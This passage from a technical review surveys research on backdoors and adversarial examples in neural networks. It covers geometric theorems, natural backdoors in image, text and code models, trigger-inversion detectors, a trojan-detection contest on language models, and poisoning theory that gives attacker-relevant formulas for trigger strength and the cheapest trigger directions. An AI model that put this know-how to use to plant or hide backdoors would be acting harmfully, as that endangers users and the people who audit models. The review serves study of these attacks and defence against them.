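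High dimension can also make a change shared. Sutton and colleagues consider two classes that each fill a unit ball, separated by a flat boundary. In high dimensions, nearly all points of one class lie at about the same distance from the boundary, so what works for one tends to work for the rest. If a change pushes one point past the boundary by more than γ, the probability that it also flips another random point of that class is at least

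(1 − A(1 − γ²/4)^(n/2))²,

where A measures how unevenly the class fills its ball and equals 1 for a uniform spread. With A = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is about 1% at n = 100 and 96% at n = 3,072.

These shared changes are the closest thing to a trigger in the theory of adversarial examples, and they occur in models nobody has tampered with (natural backdoors). However, they depend on a regularity in the boundary as well as on the number of dimensions.

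### Data that fill little of the space

The sphere and cube theorems weaken as V grows, and V can grow very fast. If V grows like exp(an) for some constant a, the distance in the sphere theorem approaches √(2a) instead of shrinking to zero.

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) base their reply on this weakness. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−nε). This is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which makes adversarial examples common when probability is spread widely rather than packed tightly, as it is here. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* calls such tightly packed data localised.

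Pal and colleagues prove that if any classifier withstands changes of size ε on nearly all inputs, at least one class must be localised, meaning that most of its inputs lie in a set of small volume. This is because inputs are safe only if they are more than ε from the edge of their class's region, and in high dimensions the layer within ε of the edge holds nearly all of the region's volume. The converse needs an extra condition, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. A robust classifier exists if the sets for different classes are more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap.

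One of their examples is on the sphere. One class lies within 0.1 radians of a fixed point, and its density rises without limit near that point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. V is infinite for the first class, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies close to 90 degrees from the fixed point. A classifier with its boundary 0.5 radians from that point would therefore still classify practically every input correctly after a change of almost 0.4 radians, far more than the 0.052 radians at which 99% of a uniform class is vulnerable.

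The earlier theorems remain true for data that are spread out, and Pal and colleagues don't dispute them. Their own result shows that a robust classifier exists but doesn't give a general way to find it.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality* tests which case real images resemble by estimating the volume of image classes. It fits a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. In a collection of vegetable seed photographs, the average volume was exp(−0.80n) at 32 × 32 pixels and exp(−2.91n) at 96 × 96. These figures are rough because the estimate needs more images than dimensions, and most of the images had to be made by flipping, rotating or otherwise altering originals. But the figures could be far off without changing the conclusion that the cube theorem does not explain the attacks in the study. At 32 × 32, the theorem would apply only to changes with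 a mean squared size above 0.25, which means altering a typical pixel by half of its full range. The attacks needed a mean squared size typically between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

The theorem therefore can't explain why those attacks worked. The attacks also became easier at higher resolution. For an EfficientNet classifier trained to resist attacks, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed images fell from 0.00067 at 64 × 64 to 0.000022 at 400 × 400. The equivalent Euclidean distance rose only from 2.9 to 3.2, although the number of pixel values rose 39-fold.

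Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues suggest that dimension alone doesn't explain vulnerability to adversarial examples, and that training and image complexity also matter. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this doesn't change the best achievable robustness after adjusting for image size. Yet classifiers trained the ordinary way were easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while those trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted scaling. They also compared enlarged MNIST with CIFAR-10 at almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072) and found the CIFAR-10 classifiers far more vulnerable.

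*The Role of Input Dimensionality* leaves open whether the trend with resolution comes from geometry and data or from network architecture. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

A robust classifier could still contain a backdoor. Robustness covers only changes up to some size ε, and localised data leave most of the input space empty, so an attacker can put a trigger region more than ε away from the data. Many triggers change inputs enough to reach such a region. The Adap-Patch trigger changes CIFAR-10 images by 6.77 in Euclidean distance, many times the 0.23 in Ford and colleagues' example.

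### Random weights instead of random data

One line of work avoids the objection about data by making the network random. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, takes any fixed input and draws the weights at random, as at the start of training. The input has n positions with d channels each. Rotating the channels in the same way at every position has the same effect as rotating the random weights of the first layer, which leaves their distribution unchanged.

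Suppose that the activation functions are odd, so that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. The rotations that give a positive output and those that give a negative one then each make up half of all rotations. The isoperimetric argument works on the space of rotations as it does on the sphere, so almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), either the output is zero or some input whose output has the opposite sign lies within a relative distance of τ/√(d−2) times a factor that is at most 1 and much smaller for typical inputs.

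For a 95% guarantee with 1,024 channels, this distance is at most 34% of the input's length. It is about 1% for a typical input with as many positions as channels. The bound is not useful for an ordinary photograph, which has only three colour channels. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks of fixed depth, with extra logarithmic factors.

Earlier work on fully connected random networks showed that gradient steps can find a nearby input with a different output, whereas Daniely's proof shows only that one exists. Because these networks are untrained, the result doesn't establish what training adds or removes. It does show that such inputs are poor evidence of tampering, since networks have them before training.

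### What carries over to backdoors

The theorems support the geometric account's claim that a rare region can lie near almost every input, provided the data are spread widely. They don't explain how the region got there or why it produces the output an attacker wants.

An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger before anyone uses the model, whereas the theorems apply to a finished classifier, whose weak points the attacker must take as they are. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe backdoors with a secret key that have two properties concentration of measure doesn't guarantee: they work on every input, and they change far fewer than √n bits, sometimes only a power of log n.

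The theorems also do not explain how a weak point could stay secret. In Sutton and colleagues' two-ball model, the gradient of the loss points exactly along the best attack, so anyone who can compute it can find the weak point. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that finding adversarial examples could be computationally hard even where they must exist. But their theorem does not explain why it would be hard for everyone except one person, as the owner of a secret trigger needs it to be.

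The theorems also explain little about why backdoors persist. Because they hold for any classifier, a retrained model will have weak points too, provided the data meet the assumptions. But these needn't be the same weak points, and a backdoor persists only if the old trigger still produces the attacker's output. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, describes widespread reports that the same change works on different classifiers. The sphere and cube theorems can't account for this, because their guarantees hold even for classifiers whose boundaries have nothing in common. According to the survey, another isoperimetric analysis, *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), studies data generated by applying a smooth function to Gaussian noise, and shows that a successful change can transfer between two classifiers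 if both are accurate. That helps to explain why weak points recur, but it doesn't show that a trigger an attacker chose in advance would survive retraining.

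## Triggers as ordinary features, including ones clean models already have

Work on universal perturbations showed that a single small change can fool an untampered image classifier on most inputs. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) look for the origin of such patterns in the training data instead of in geometry. They treat a trigger as one more feature that helps a network predict the labels, and argue that no method can tell it from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

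In one of their experiments, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Networks trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" when the researchers added a hat to other images. A picture of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labelled, so it is hard to say why a detector should remove it. An attacker may not need to alter the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer".

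Classical methods for cleaning corrupted data rely on a description of the clean data, such as that they are roughly Gaussian. Nobody has such a description of photographs, so every backdoor defence makes its own assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out how each can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster, but attackers can design examples that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true of a trigger such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the network on clean data, but in some clean-label attacks they do. Certified defences assume that useful features appear in more examples than an attacker could poison, but many appear in only a few.

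These examples are persuasive evidence of a limit on what the training data alone can reveal, but they don't prove it. A defender may have other evidence, such as which pictures came from an untrusted supplier.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's own success. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains the trigger". Its support is the set of training examples that have it. To measure its strength, they train many networks on random subsets of the training set. They write g(k) for the average output on examples with the feature when the subset contains exactly k such examples, leaving out the one under test. The output here is the margin by which the network favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is

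s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the gain from one more example. One more picture of a rare dog breed teaches a network a lot about that breed, while one more picture with sky in it changes little.

Suppose the trigger appears in p examples and each subset contains a fraction α of the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that at k = αp, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in p examples, by at least some δ > 0. They justify this by noting that the trigger fails when k = 0 and works when k = p, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. That conclusion is weaker than their assumption, which is about the slope at k = αp and compares the trigger with all those other features.

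To detect the trigger, the method fits a linear model for each example z. This "datamodel" predicts the network's output on z from the list of training examples in the subset, and its weights measure how much each training example helps with z. The strength of a feature is then approximately

(average weight of examples with the feature) − (average weight of examples without it),

averaged over every z in the support. Finding the trigger becomes a search for the p examples that help one another most.

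If the linear models are accurate enough, the best set is exactly the poisoned one. The proof requires δ to exceed 2pC√ε · n^(1/4), where ε bounds the linear models' mean squared error, n is the number of training examples and C is a constant. For CIFAR-10 with a 1.5% poison fraction, this comes to about 22,000 × C√ε, a demanding condition. Finding the best set exactly is also NP-hard, so the researchers run a greedy search 1,000 times for each of several set sizes and score examples by how often the search selects them. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

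The researchers tried eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each. Their scores ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one 74% to 96% of the time (this measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%). They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, or 20% in one case, and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose to 83% to 85%, from as low as 11% with no defence, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better on six of the attacks but left accuracy on triggered images at 71% for a clean-label attack with a 10% poison fraction.

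The assumption failed in one of the eight cases, a dirty-label attack with a 5% poison fraction. A typical half of the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned examples, enough for the networks to learn the trigger so thoroughly that more examples added nothing. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero, although the attack worked very well. Even an estimate that used the true list of poisoned examples had an AUROC of only 60.9%. With subsets of 30%, or about 750 poisoned examples, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. Another attack with the same poison fraction didn't have this problem with 50% subsets, so the right subset size depends on the trigger, which the defender hasn't seen.

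A natural feature could also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to prefer the planted one. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove weaknesses, but less so if the aim is to find out whether somebody attacked the model. Every dataset has a strongest feature, so the search will return a candidate even when the dataset is clean.

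### Natural backdoors in downloaded models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, measured how often clean models already contain working triggers. For each of 20 kinds of planted backdoor, 11 for images and nine for text, they looked for a counterpart in normally trained models published online. They define a natural backdoor as an input transformation that makes an accurate model assign most inputs of a class to a chosen label, without changing what a person would see. No formula captures human perception, so in practice they limit the size of the change to β, measured in a space that suits the trigger.

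The search adjusts a transformation g to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over some clean images:

loss(f(g(x)), t) + λk · (size of change / β)^b.

The first term rewards reaching the target label t. The second grows steeply as the change approaches the limit. For local triggers, g replaces part of the image with a pattern. For triggers that affect the whole image, g converts the image into internal features, alters them slightly and converts them back. Most searches on CIFAR-10 models used only 100 images, and a trigger counted only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

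The table gives the results for 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the best of five or six target labels for each.

| Planted attack | What its trigger does | Average success of natural counterpart | Range over 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | mixes in half of another image | over 99.9% | all above 99% |
| Invisible | adds a faint, image-specific pattern | 95.5% | 73–100% |
| DFST | gives the image a sunrise style | 89.8% | 74–98% |
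| Patch | stamps on a fixed patch | 88.3% | 76–96% |
| Blend | mixes a faint pattern into the image | 86.4% | 61–100% |
| Dynamic | varies the patch and its position | 83.6% | 59–98% |
| Reflection | adds a reflection of another image | 79.7% | 60–92% |
| SIG | adds faint stripes | 68.7% | 39–86% |
| Filter | applies a photo filter | 68.0% | 30–94% |
| Input-aware | changes a few pixels chosen for each image | 57.7% | 37–82% |
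| WaNet | warps the image slightly | 31.5% | 19–46% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that WaNet has no natural counterpart, because the twisted lines it creates don't occur in real pictures. The composite result is less impressive than it looks, because if half of a car picture now shows an aeroplane, a different answer may be sensible. The limit on size then no longer ensures that the condition about human perception is met. Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball raises the same doubt, since a photograph with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball.

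Researchers found 315 natural backdoors, which nobody had planted, in 56 models for images, text and program code. Every model had at least one. All 14 text models had natural backdoors that worked more than 80% of the time with at most ten trigger words. In one film-review classifier, the word "tomatoes" flipped 90% of test reviews from positive to negative. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 natural ones, all of the patch type. The total depends on which transformations one searches for. When the researchers tried changes to an image's frequencies, which none of the 20 attacks they studied uses, they found triggers that worked 89% of the time on average.

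Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They built triggers to work on three networks at once, then tried them on networks with different designs. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, although one feature-based trigger worked only about half the time on some networks. Retraining networks on the triggers already found helped mostly against similar triggers. In one network, it cut the success rate of patch triggers from 95% to 27% and lowered clean accuracy by two points, but composite triggers still worked every time.

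### Legitimate features in code models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, ran a similar search on models that analyse program code, using variable and function names as triggers. Renaming one variable to "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice" made the model CodeBERT classify defective code as sound. In defect detection, the triggers worked 62% or 74% of the time on UniXcoder, depending on whether they were meant to make defective code pass as sound or the reverse, but only 3% or 10% of the time on CodeT5. Triggers meant to change a chosen word in a summary or a symbol in a repair never worked more than 23% of the time, and most worked less than 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues call natural backdoors prevalent in code models, which fits their results for UniXcoder's defect detection much better than those for summaries and repairs.

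Their evidence about causes is stronger. They computed how often each word in the training data occurs with the target, and counted a word as biased if this rate was more than three standard deviations above the average. In code search and summarisation, every CodeBERT trigger they examined contained at least one biased word, and removing a biased word weakened the trigger much more than removing an unbiased one. But the most biased words on their own did only slightly better than random words, so the combination of words matters too.

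A word can be strongly associated with a label for a good reason. The C function strcpy copies text without checking that it fits, so a model that looks for security flaws should pay attention to it. Chen and colleagues consider a predictive feature a natural backdoor only if the model relies on it abnormally, giving it far more weight than the rest of the evidence supports. They accept that the boundary isn't always clear. Their tests don't establish where it lies, because a legitimate cue could also be statistically biased towards one label, and removing a word shows that the model uses it but not how much weight it deserves.

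### What a trigger search finds

Natural backdoors complicate trigger inversion because finding a trigger does not show that anyone planted it. Tao and colleagues describe a natural patch covering 0.9% of the image that made a clean ImageNet classifier choose the target label for 94% of images. The planted patch they compare it with covered 4.6%. A detector that treated smaller triggers as stronger evidence of an attack would rank the clean model as more suspicious than the poisoned one. They also cite an earlier study, Ex-ray, in which natural backdoors led scanners to flag many clean models. A detector's results therefore need to be compared with what the same search finds in clean models of the same design, trained on similar data.

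*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) shows how much such a baseline can help. It describes a 2022 contest in which teams received 1,000 training networks labelled as clean or "trojaned" (backdoored). On unseen networks, the best detector reached an AUROC of 99.98%, compared with 73.7% for Neural Cleanse. The winning team's detector learned from simple statistics of the weights and did not need to find a trigger. Somebody who downloads a single model has no such collection of labelled networks to learn from.

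Recovering the planted trigger was much harder. In a separate track, every network had a planted patch, and teams had to predict its position and shape. The best prediction overlapped the true patch by only 28.4% (the shared area divided by the combined area). Mazeika and colleagues note that an attack may accidentally create several triggers, which would make a perfect score an unreasonable target. But they had trained these networks to ignore incorrect triggers, so extra triggers probably explain only part of the shortfall.

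The clearest evidence of mistaken recovery comes from the contest's 2023 edition, which used language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers planted 1,000 trigger phrases in each model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Teams received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. The winning team's phrases scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the required outputs, but only 0.167 for similarity to the planted phrases. Random sentences of a similar kind scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for similarity through accidental matches. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026), by a participant in the contest, cites the gap between the winning team's two scores as a reason to doubt that current methods of reconstructing triggers are suitable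 for auditing models.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won one track, explain in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* why their search missed planted triggers. When they started the search from known planted triggers, it stayed there for about 33% of them in the smaller model used for the final test, and for only 5.5% in an earlier practice model. From the rest it moved to other phrases that produced the output more reliably, so a search for the most effective trigger will often pass over the planted one. These results don't show how many of the other phrases would work on a clean model, because planting 1,000 triggers may have created some of them. One hint that it did is that the search was much faster, sometimes needing only one to three steps, when it started from a trigger planted for an unrelated output.

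Trigger inversion can still help determine whether a model has a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, review a US intelligence research programme that ran detection contests for several years. They judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in those contests, especially as models grew. They also report that natural backdoors make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

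### How planted triggers differ from natural ones

One objection to treating planted and natural triggers alike is that an attacker can make a planted trigger smaller, stronger or more secret than anything the data would produce. The evidence on size is mixed. Tao and colleagues' natural patch was about a fifth of the area of the planted one, but an attacker doesn't have to use a large patch. WaNet supports the objection better, because the slight warping it uses as a trigger rarely works on models not trained to respond to it.

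Planted triggers are often stronger than natural ones. Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in the same three code models and reached close to 100% success in defect detection, while natural triggers averaged 38%, 6% and 68%. The gap was smaller for images in Tajalli and colleagues' test, where natural patches worked 88% of the time on average and the BadNets square worked every time.

A stronger trigger can be easier to notice. Tao and colleagues found that STRIP, which blends each image with others, works poorly against natural triggers. For universal patches, it missed at least 20% of triggered images on 17 of 20 models. They suggest that natural triggers mix with the ordinary features of the blended images, whereas a planted colour patch stands out. Chen and colleagues found that in CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger moved the internal representation by 7.82 on average and a natural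 one by 2.82, though in the first seven layers the natural trigger moved it further. These tests separate typical planted triggers from natural ones, which limits how far Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies in practice, but an attacker could still choose a trigger like the hat.

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor by deleting neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs and then briefly retraining the network. Tao and colleagues found that it hardly affects natural backdoors, and their explanation is that these backdoors use features learned from normal data. A planted trigger built from such features might survive for the same reason, but they didn't test one.

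Secrecy only partly favours the attacker. Anyone with a similar model can search for natural triggers, and those Tao and colleagues found often worked on networks they hadn't searched. Chen and colleagues transferred one from a small imitation of GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 itself, though it worked only 12% of the time. By contrast, no team in the 2023 competition recovered the planted phrases, despite having the full list of harmful outputs and 200 example triggers, but the teams did find other phrases that produced those outputs.

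## Why a few poisoned examples install a trigger without lowering clean accuracy

Clean models already respond to some triggers, but an attacker who wants to use a particular trigger must get the model to learn it from a few poisoned examples among many clean ones. BadNets does this without lowering clean accuracy. Several theories now explain how this is possible in models simple enough to analyse mathematically. They share the idea that a trigger moves the poisoned examples to a region where clean data are rare or absent, so the model can fit both the poisoned and the clean examples.

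### Room for an extra rule

Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) examines when a family of classifiers can learn a backdoor and still label clean data correctly. It assumes that some classifier in the family labels all clean data correctly. The family's memorisation capacity is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs that its classifiers can label in any combination, with one label per set, while still labelling clean data correctly with probability 1. For a backdoor, the relevant sets contain inputs made by adding a trigger to examples from the class the attacker wants misclassified.

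If the capacity for such sets is at least one, a backdoor exists. The attacker needs a number of poisoned examples of order

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the chance that the attack as a whole fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in this expression, so the poison fraction can shrink towards zero as the training set grows. A capacity of k leaves room for k backdoors at once.

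Linear classifiers give the simplest example. Suppose inputs have d coordinates, but clean data and the weight vector w lie in an s-dimensional subspace. The trigger adds a vector η perpendicular to that subspace. Changing the weights from w to w − cη doesn't change the score of a clean input x, because η·x = 0. The score of the triggered input x + η falls by c‖η‖², which is enough to change its label if c is large. There are d − s independent directions like this, so the capacity is at least d − s. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction works too, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the data lie.

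Manoj and Blum also prove that a backdoor meeting their conditions is impossible when the capacity is zero. Linear classifiers have zero capacity when their data fill a convex region, since any other linear classifier would mislabel part of the region. But the conditions require the model to fit every clean and poisoned example perfectly, so zero capacity does not rule out a backdoor that slightly lowers accuracy.

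Their estimate of the number of poisoned examples needed is also very conservative. For a linear classifier on 3,072 pixel values with ε = 10%, the expression gives about 31,000 examples before any constant factor, while BadNets needed 150 in a much more complex network.

### Poisoning two overlapping clouds

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how a backdoor affects clean accuracy when clean data can fall anywhere in the input space. Their clean data form two Gaussian classes of equal size, centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the first class, adds a trigger αv to each example, where v is a unit vector and α is the trigger strength, and gives these examples the other class's label. Since the attacker poisons only one class, this alters a fraction π/2 of the training set.

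Two numbers describe the geometry:

- S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of either cloud, in standard deviations of the noise. The best possible clean accuracy is Φ(S), where Φ is the normal distribution function.
- T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) converts trigger strength into the same units, so the trigger moves an input by A = αT standard deviations. If v is a principal direction of the data, along which they have standard deviation s, then T = 1/s.

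The main results concern a trigger that a clean model ignores, which requires μᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0. The model is a single neuron with a linear part and a squared part,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and its label is the sign of f(x). Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label.

Seddik and Seddik compare two training regimes. In the lazy regime, a network's internal features stay almost fixed and only the final linear step adapts. They model this with β = 0, because a fixed random direction u in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the trigger and hardly responds to it. In the feature-learning regime, the features adapt to the data, and u becomes the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger.

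In the lazy regime, the poisoned examples create a correlation between the trigger direction and the attacker's label. For small π, training responds with a weight along that direction of about

−πA(1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²)).

A triggered input lies A further along the same direction, so its score falls in proportion to πA². The effect levels off as πA² grows, because a small weight is then enough to fit the distant poisoned examples. If π shrinks to zero while e = πA² stays fixed, the attack success rate approaches

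Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2)).

With feature learning, training also sets β to about −πA²(1 + 2S²)/(2(1 + S²)). The squared part of the neuron multiplies this by A²/2 on a triggered input, so the score falls in proportion to πA⁴. The limit has the same form, with q = πA⁴ in place of e:

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · q/(q + 4)).

Setting each limit equal to a target success rate a gives the strength the attacker needs. With κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a))/(1 + 2S²), the results are

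- lazy: α = (1/T) · [2κ/((1 − κ)π)]^(1/2)
- feature learning: α = (1/T) · [4κ/((1 − κ)π)]^(1/4).

An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the lazy regime, but only 3.2 times as strong with feature learning.

When S = 1.5 (which gives a clean accuracy of 93.3%), T = 1 and the target success rate is 90%, κ is 0.759 and the required strengths are as follows.

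| Poison fraction π | Lazy | Feature learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

These formulas are limits for small π, so they are less accurate in the top row. According to the paper's exact expressions, a strength of 6 at π = 0.01 gives a success rate of only about 80% with feature learning, and reaching 90% requires a strength of about 7.7. The lazy figure of 25 barely changes. At π = 0.0001, a strength of 18.8 gives about 89%, so the limit is nearly right.

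### Why clean accuracy hardly moves

The wrong labels shift the decision boundary slightly towards the class the attacker poisoned. To first order in π, that class loses as much accuracy as the other gains, so the average accuracy of the two classes is Φ(S) plus an error of order π². This holds in both regimes and for any trigger strength.

With S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, one class's accuracy rises by about 0.28 percentage points and the other's falls by about the same amount. Seddik and Seddik conclude that the attack leaves no first-order trace for a defender to detect, which is true of overall accuracy but not of per-class accuracy. The per-class trace would be hard to use, though, because a slight class imbalance in clean data would shift the boundary in much the same way.

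Feature learning doesn't raise the highest success rate an attacker can reach. As π shrinks, the maximum in both regimes is Φ((1 + S²)/S), or 98.5% in this example, because ordinary variation among inputs makes the attack fail on a few triggered ones, however strong the trigger is.

### How much the experiments support

The feature-learning formula assumes that u already points at the trigger. To check this, Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, with π = 0.1. The overlap between the learned direction and the ideal one was 95% of its maximum for a trigger of 4 standard deviations and 64% for one of 16. Training doesn't need to find the trigger direction exactly, because the formula's scaling applies once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which is 32% at π = 0.01 and 10% at π = 0.0001.

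However, the clean data in this model don't require the squared part. Its weight β is exactly zero without poison, so it is available to respond to the trigger, much like the spare capacity in Manoj and Blum's theory. In a real network, the clean task may use the same units, and the calculation doesn't account for competition between the two uses.

The researchers also tested their theory using three pairs of image classes: 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They estimated each pair's mean and covariance, then trained on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian clouds with those values instead of on the images themselves. The required strength followed slopes close to −1/2 and −1/4, as predicted. The tests therefore check the formulas for realistic covariances, but they don't show whether real images behave like Gaussian clouds. The smallest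 π tested was 0.01, so the lower rows of the table above are extrapolations.

Reported attack success was much higher with feature learning than without it. For MNIST at π = 0.01 and α = 1, the rates were 97% with feature learning and 15% without. For CIFAR-10 at α = 3, they were 97% and 28%. But clean accuracy on MNIST also differed, at 97% with feature learning and 85% without, although the theory predicts the same value in both regimes. The two MNIST models must therefore have differed in more than their response to the trigger, which makes the size of the gap in attack success hard to interpret.

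Seddik and Seddik provide better evidence by training a neural network with and without feature learning. With feature learning, a weaker trigger was enough to install the backdoor at every poison fraction, on synthetic data and all three image collections. This supports the claim that feature learning makes backdoors easier to install, though not necessarily the exact exponent.

The paper links its result to the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with its training data. The quarter-power law only partly explains this finding, because with a fixed number of poisoned examples, a dataset 100 times as large would still require a trigger 3.2 times as strong. Manoj and Blum's theorem does give a constant number, because their learner fits every example exactly. Least squares instead minimises an average error, in which a fixed number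 of poisoned examples counts for less as the dataset grows.

### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and afterwards. An attacker may have more freedom to choose the strength in training, because physical limits such as the size of a sticker on a road sign apply only to the trigger used later. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the later strength fixed and vary the training strength. They study linear classifiers on Gaussian clouds when the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of training examples. They write φ for the share of the whole training set that the attacker alters.

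The attack depends on how much weight the classifier puts on the trigger direction. For a squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the classes, this weight is approximately

(constant × α) / (B + Cα²),

where B and C are positive and don't depend on α. The weight rises, peaks and then falls. The peak is at

α*² = B/C = (1 + τg_μ) / (τφg_v(1 + τ(1 − φ)g_μ)),

where g_μ = μᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹μ and g_v = vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v. Here λ is the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how limited the training data are.

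The formula becomes much simpler if φ is small and regularisation is negligible. For a trigger along a principal direction in which the data have standard deviation s, it reduces to

α* ≈ s/√φ.

The peak is then at a training trigger strength of about 4.5 standard deviations when 5% of examples are poisoned, and about 32 when 0.1% are. A weaker training trigger is hard to separate from ordinary variation. The model can fit a stronger one with only a small weight, which has little effect on an input carrying the fixed, smaller trigger. Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak also exists for other common losses, including the logistic loss.

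This is consistent with Seddik and Seddik's lazy model, although the success rate rises steadily there. In that model, the weight on the trigger direction peaks at A ≈ √(2/π), which equals 1/√φ because φ = π/2. Success keeps rising beyond that point because the trigger applied after training also grows, which makes up for the smaller weight.

Flynn and colleagues also show that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. At zero strength, the poisoned examples are mislabelled data that pull the classifier away from the correct direction. As the trigger grows, the classifier can increasingly fit them using the trigger direction, and the part that separates the clean classes moves back towards what it would be without them. Clean accuracy therefore improves compared with training on a weak trigger, but not compared with a clean model.

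The accuracy gain predicted for strong triggers depends on having limited data. Each training set leaves some random noise in the weights, and a stronger signal for the clean classes reduces the effect of that noise. With unlimited data, both the noise and the gain vanish. For a classifier of aeroplanes and cars with about three training examples for every pixel value in an image, the noise accounted for about 20% of the variance in the output, and the trigger direction for less than 0.5%.

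Unlike Seddik and Seddik's main tests, these experiments used real images. Logistic regression on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars closely followed the theory. Flynn and colleagues then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the same two classes, with a poison fraction of 5% and a 2 × 2 pixel patch in the corner as the trigger. They varied the trigger's strength in training across 20 values from 0 to 1.5 in Euclidean length, fixed it at 0.5 in testing, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. As the training strength increased, clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked and then declined. The pattern therefore isn't limited to linear models, but this experiment doesn't test the formula for where the peak lies.

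Clean accuracy also rose in an earlier experiment. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 square in 5% of the training images. When they raised the square's pixel value from 1 to 30, on a scale from 0 to 255, the backdoor's success rate rose from 51% to 99% and clean accuracy from 82% to 93%. Both theories would predict the lack of a peak, because the square was the same in training and testing.

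### Which trigger directions are cheapest

According to both 2026 theories, a trigger of a given size works best along the directions in which clean data vary least. In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, the required strength is proportional to 1/T, and T is largest for these directions because it contains the inverse of the covariance matrix. If T = 1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the clean data along the trigger's direction, the strength of 6 in the table falls to 0.6 when s is 0.1 and rises to 12 when s is 2.

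Seddik and Seddik's commentary says the opposite of what their formulas imply. It describes T as large where the data vary a lot and concludes that triggers hidden in that variation are easier to install. The formulas agree with those of Flynn and colleagues, whose g_v equals T²/τ when there is no regularisation. The tests with Gaussian clouds placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, where, according to the formulas, it is hardest to install.

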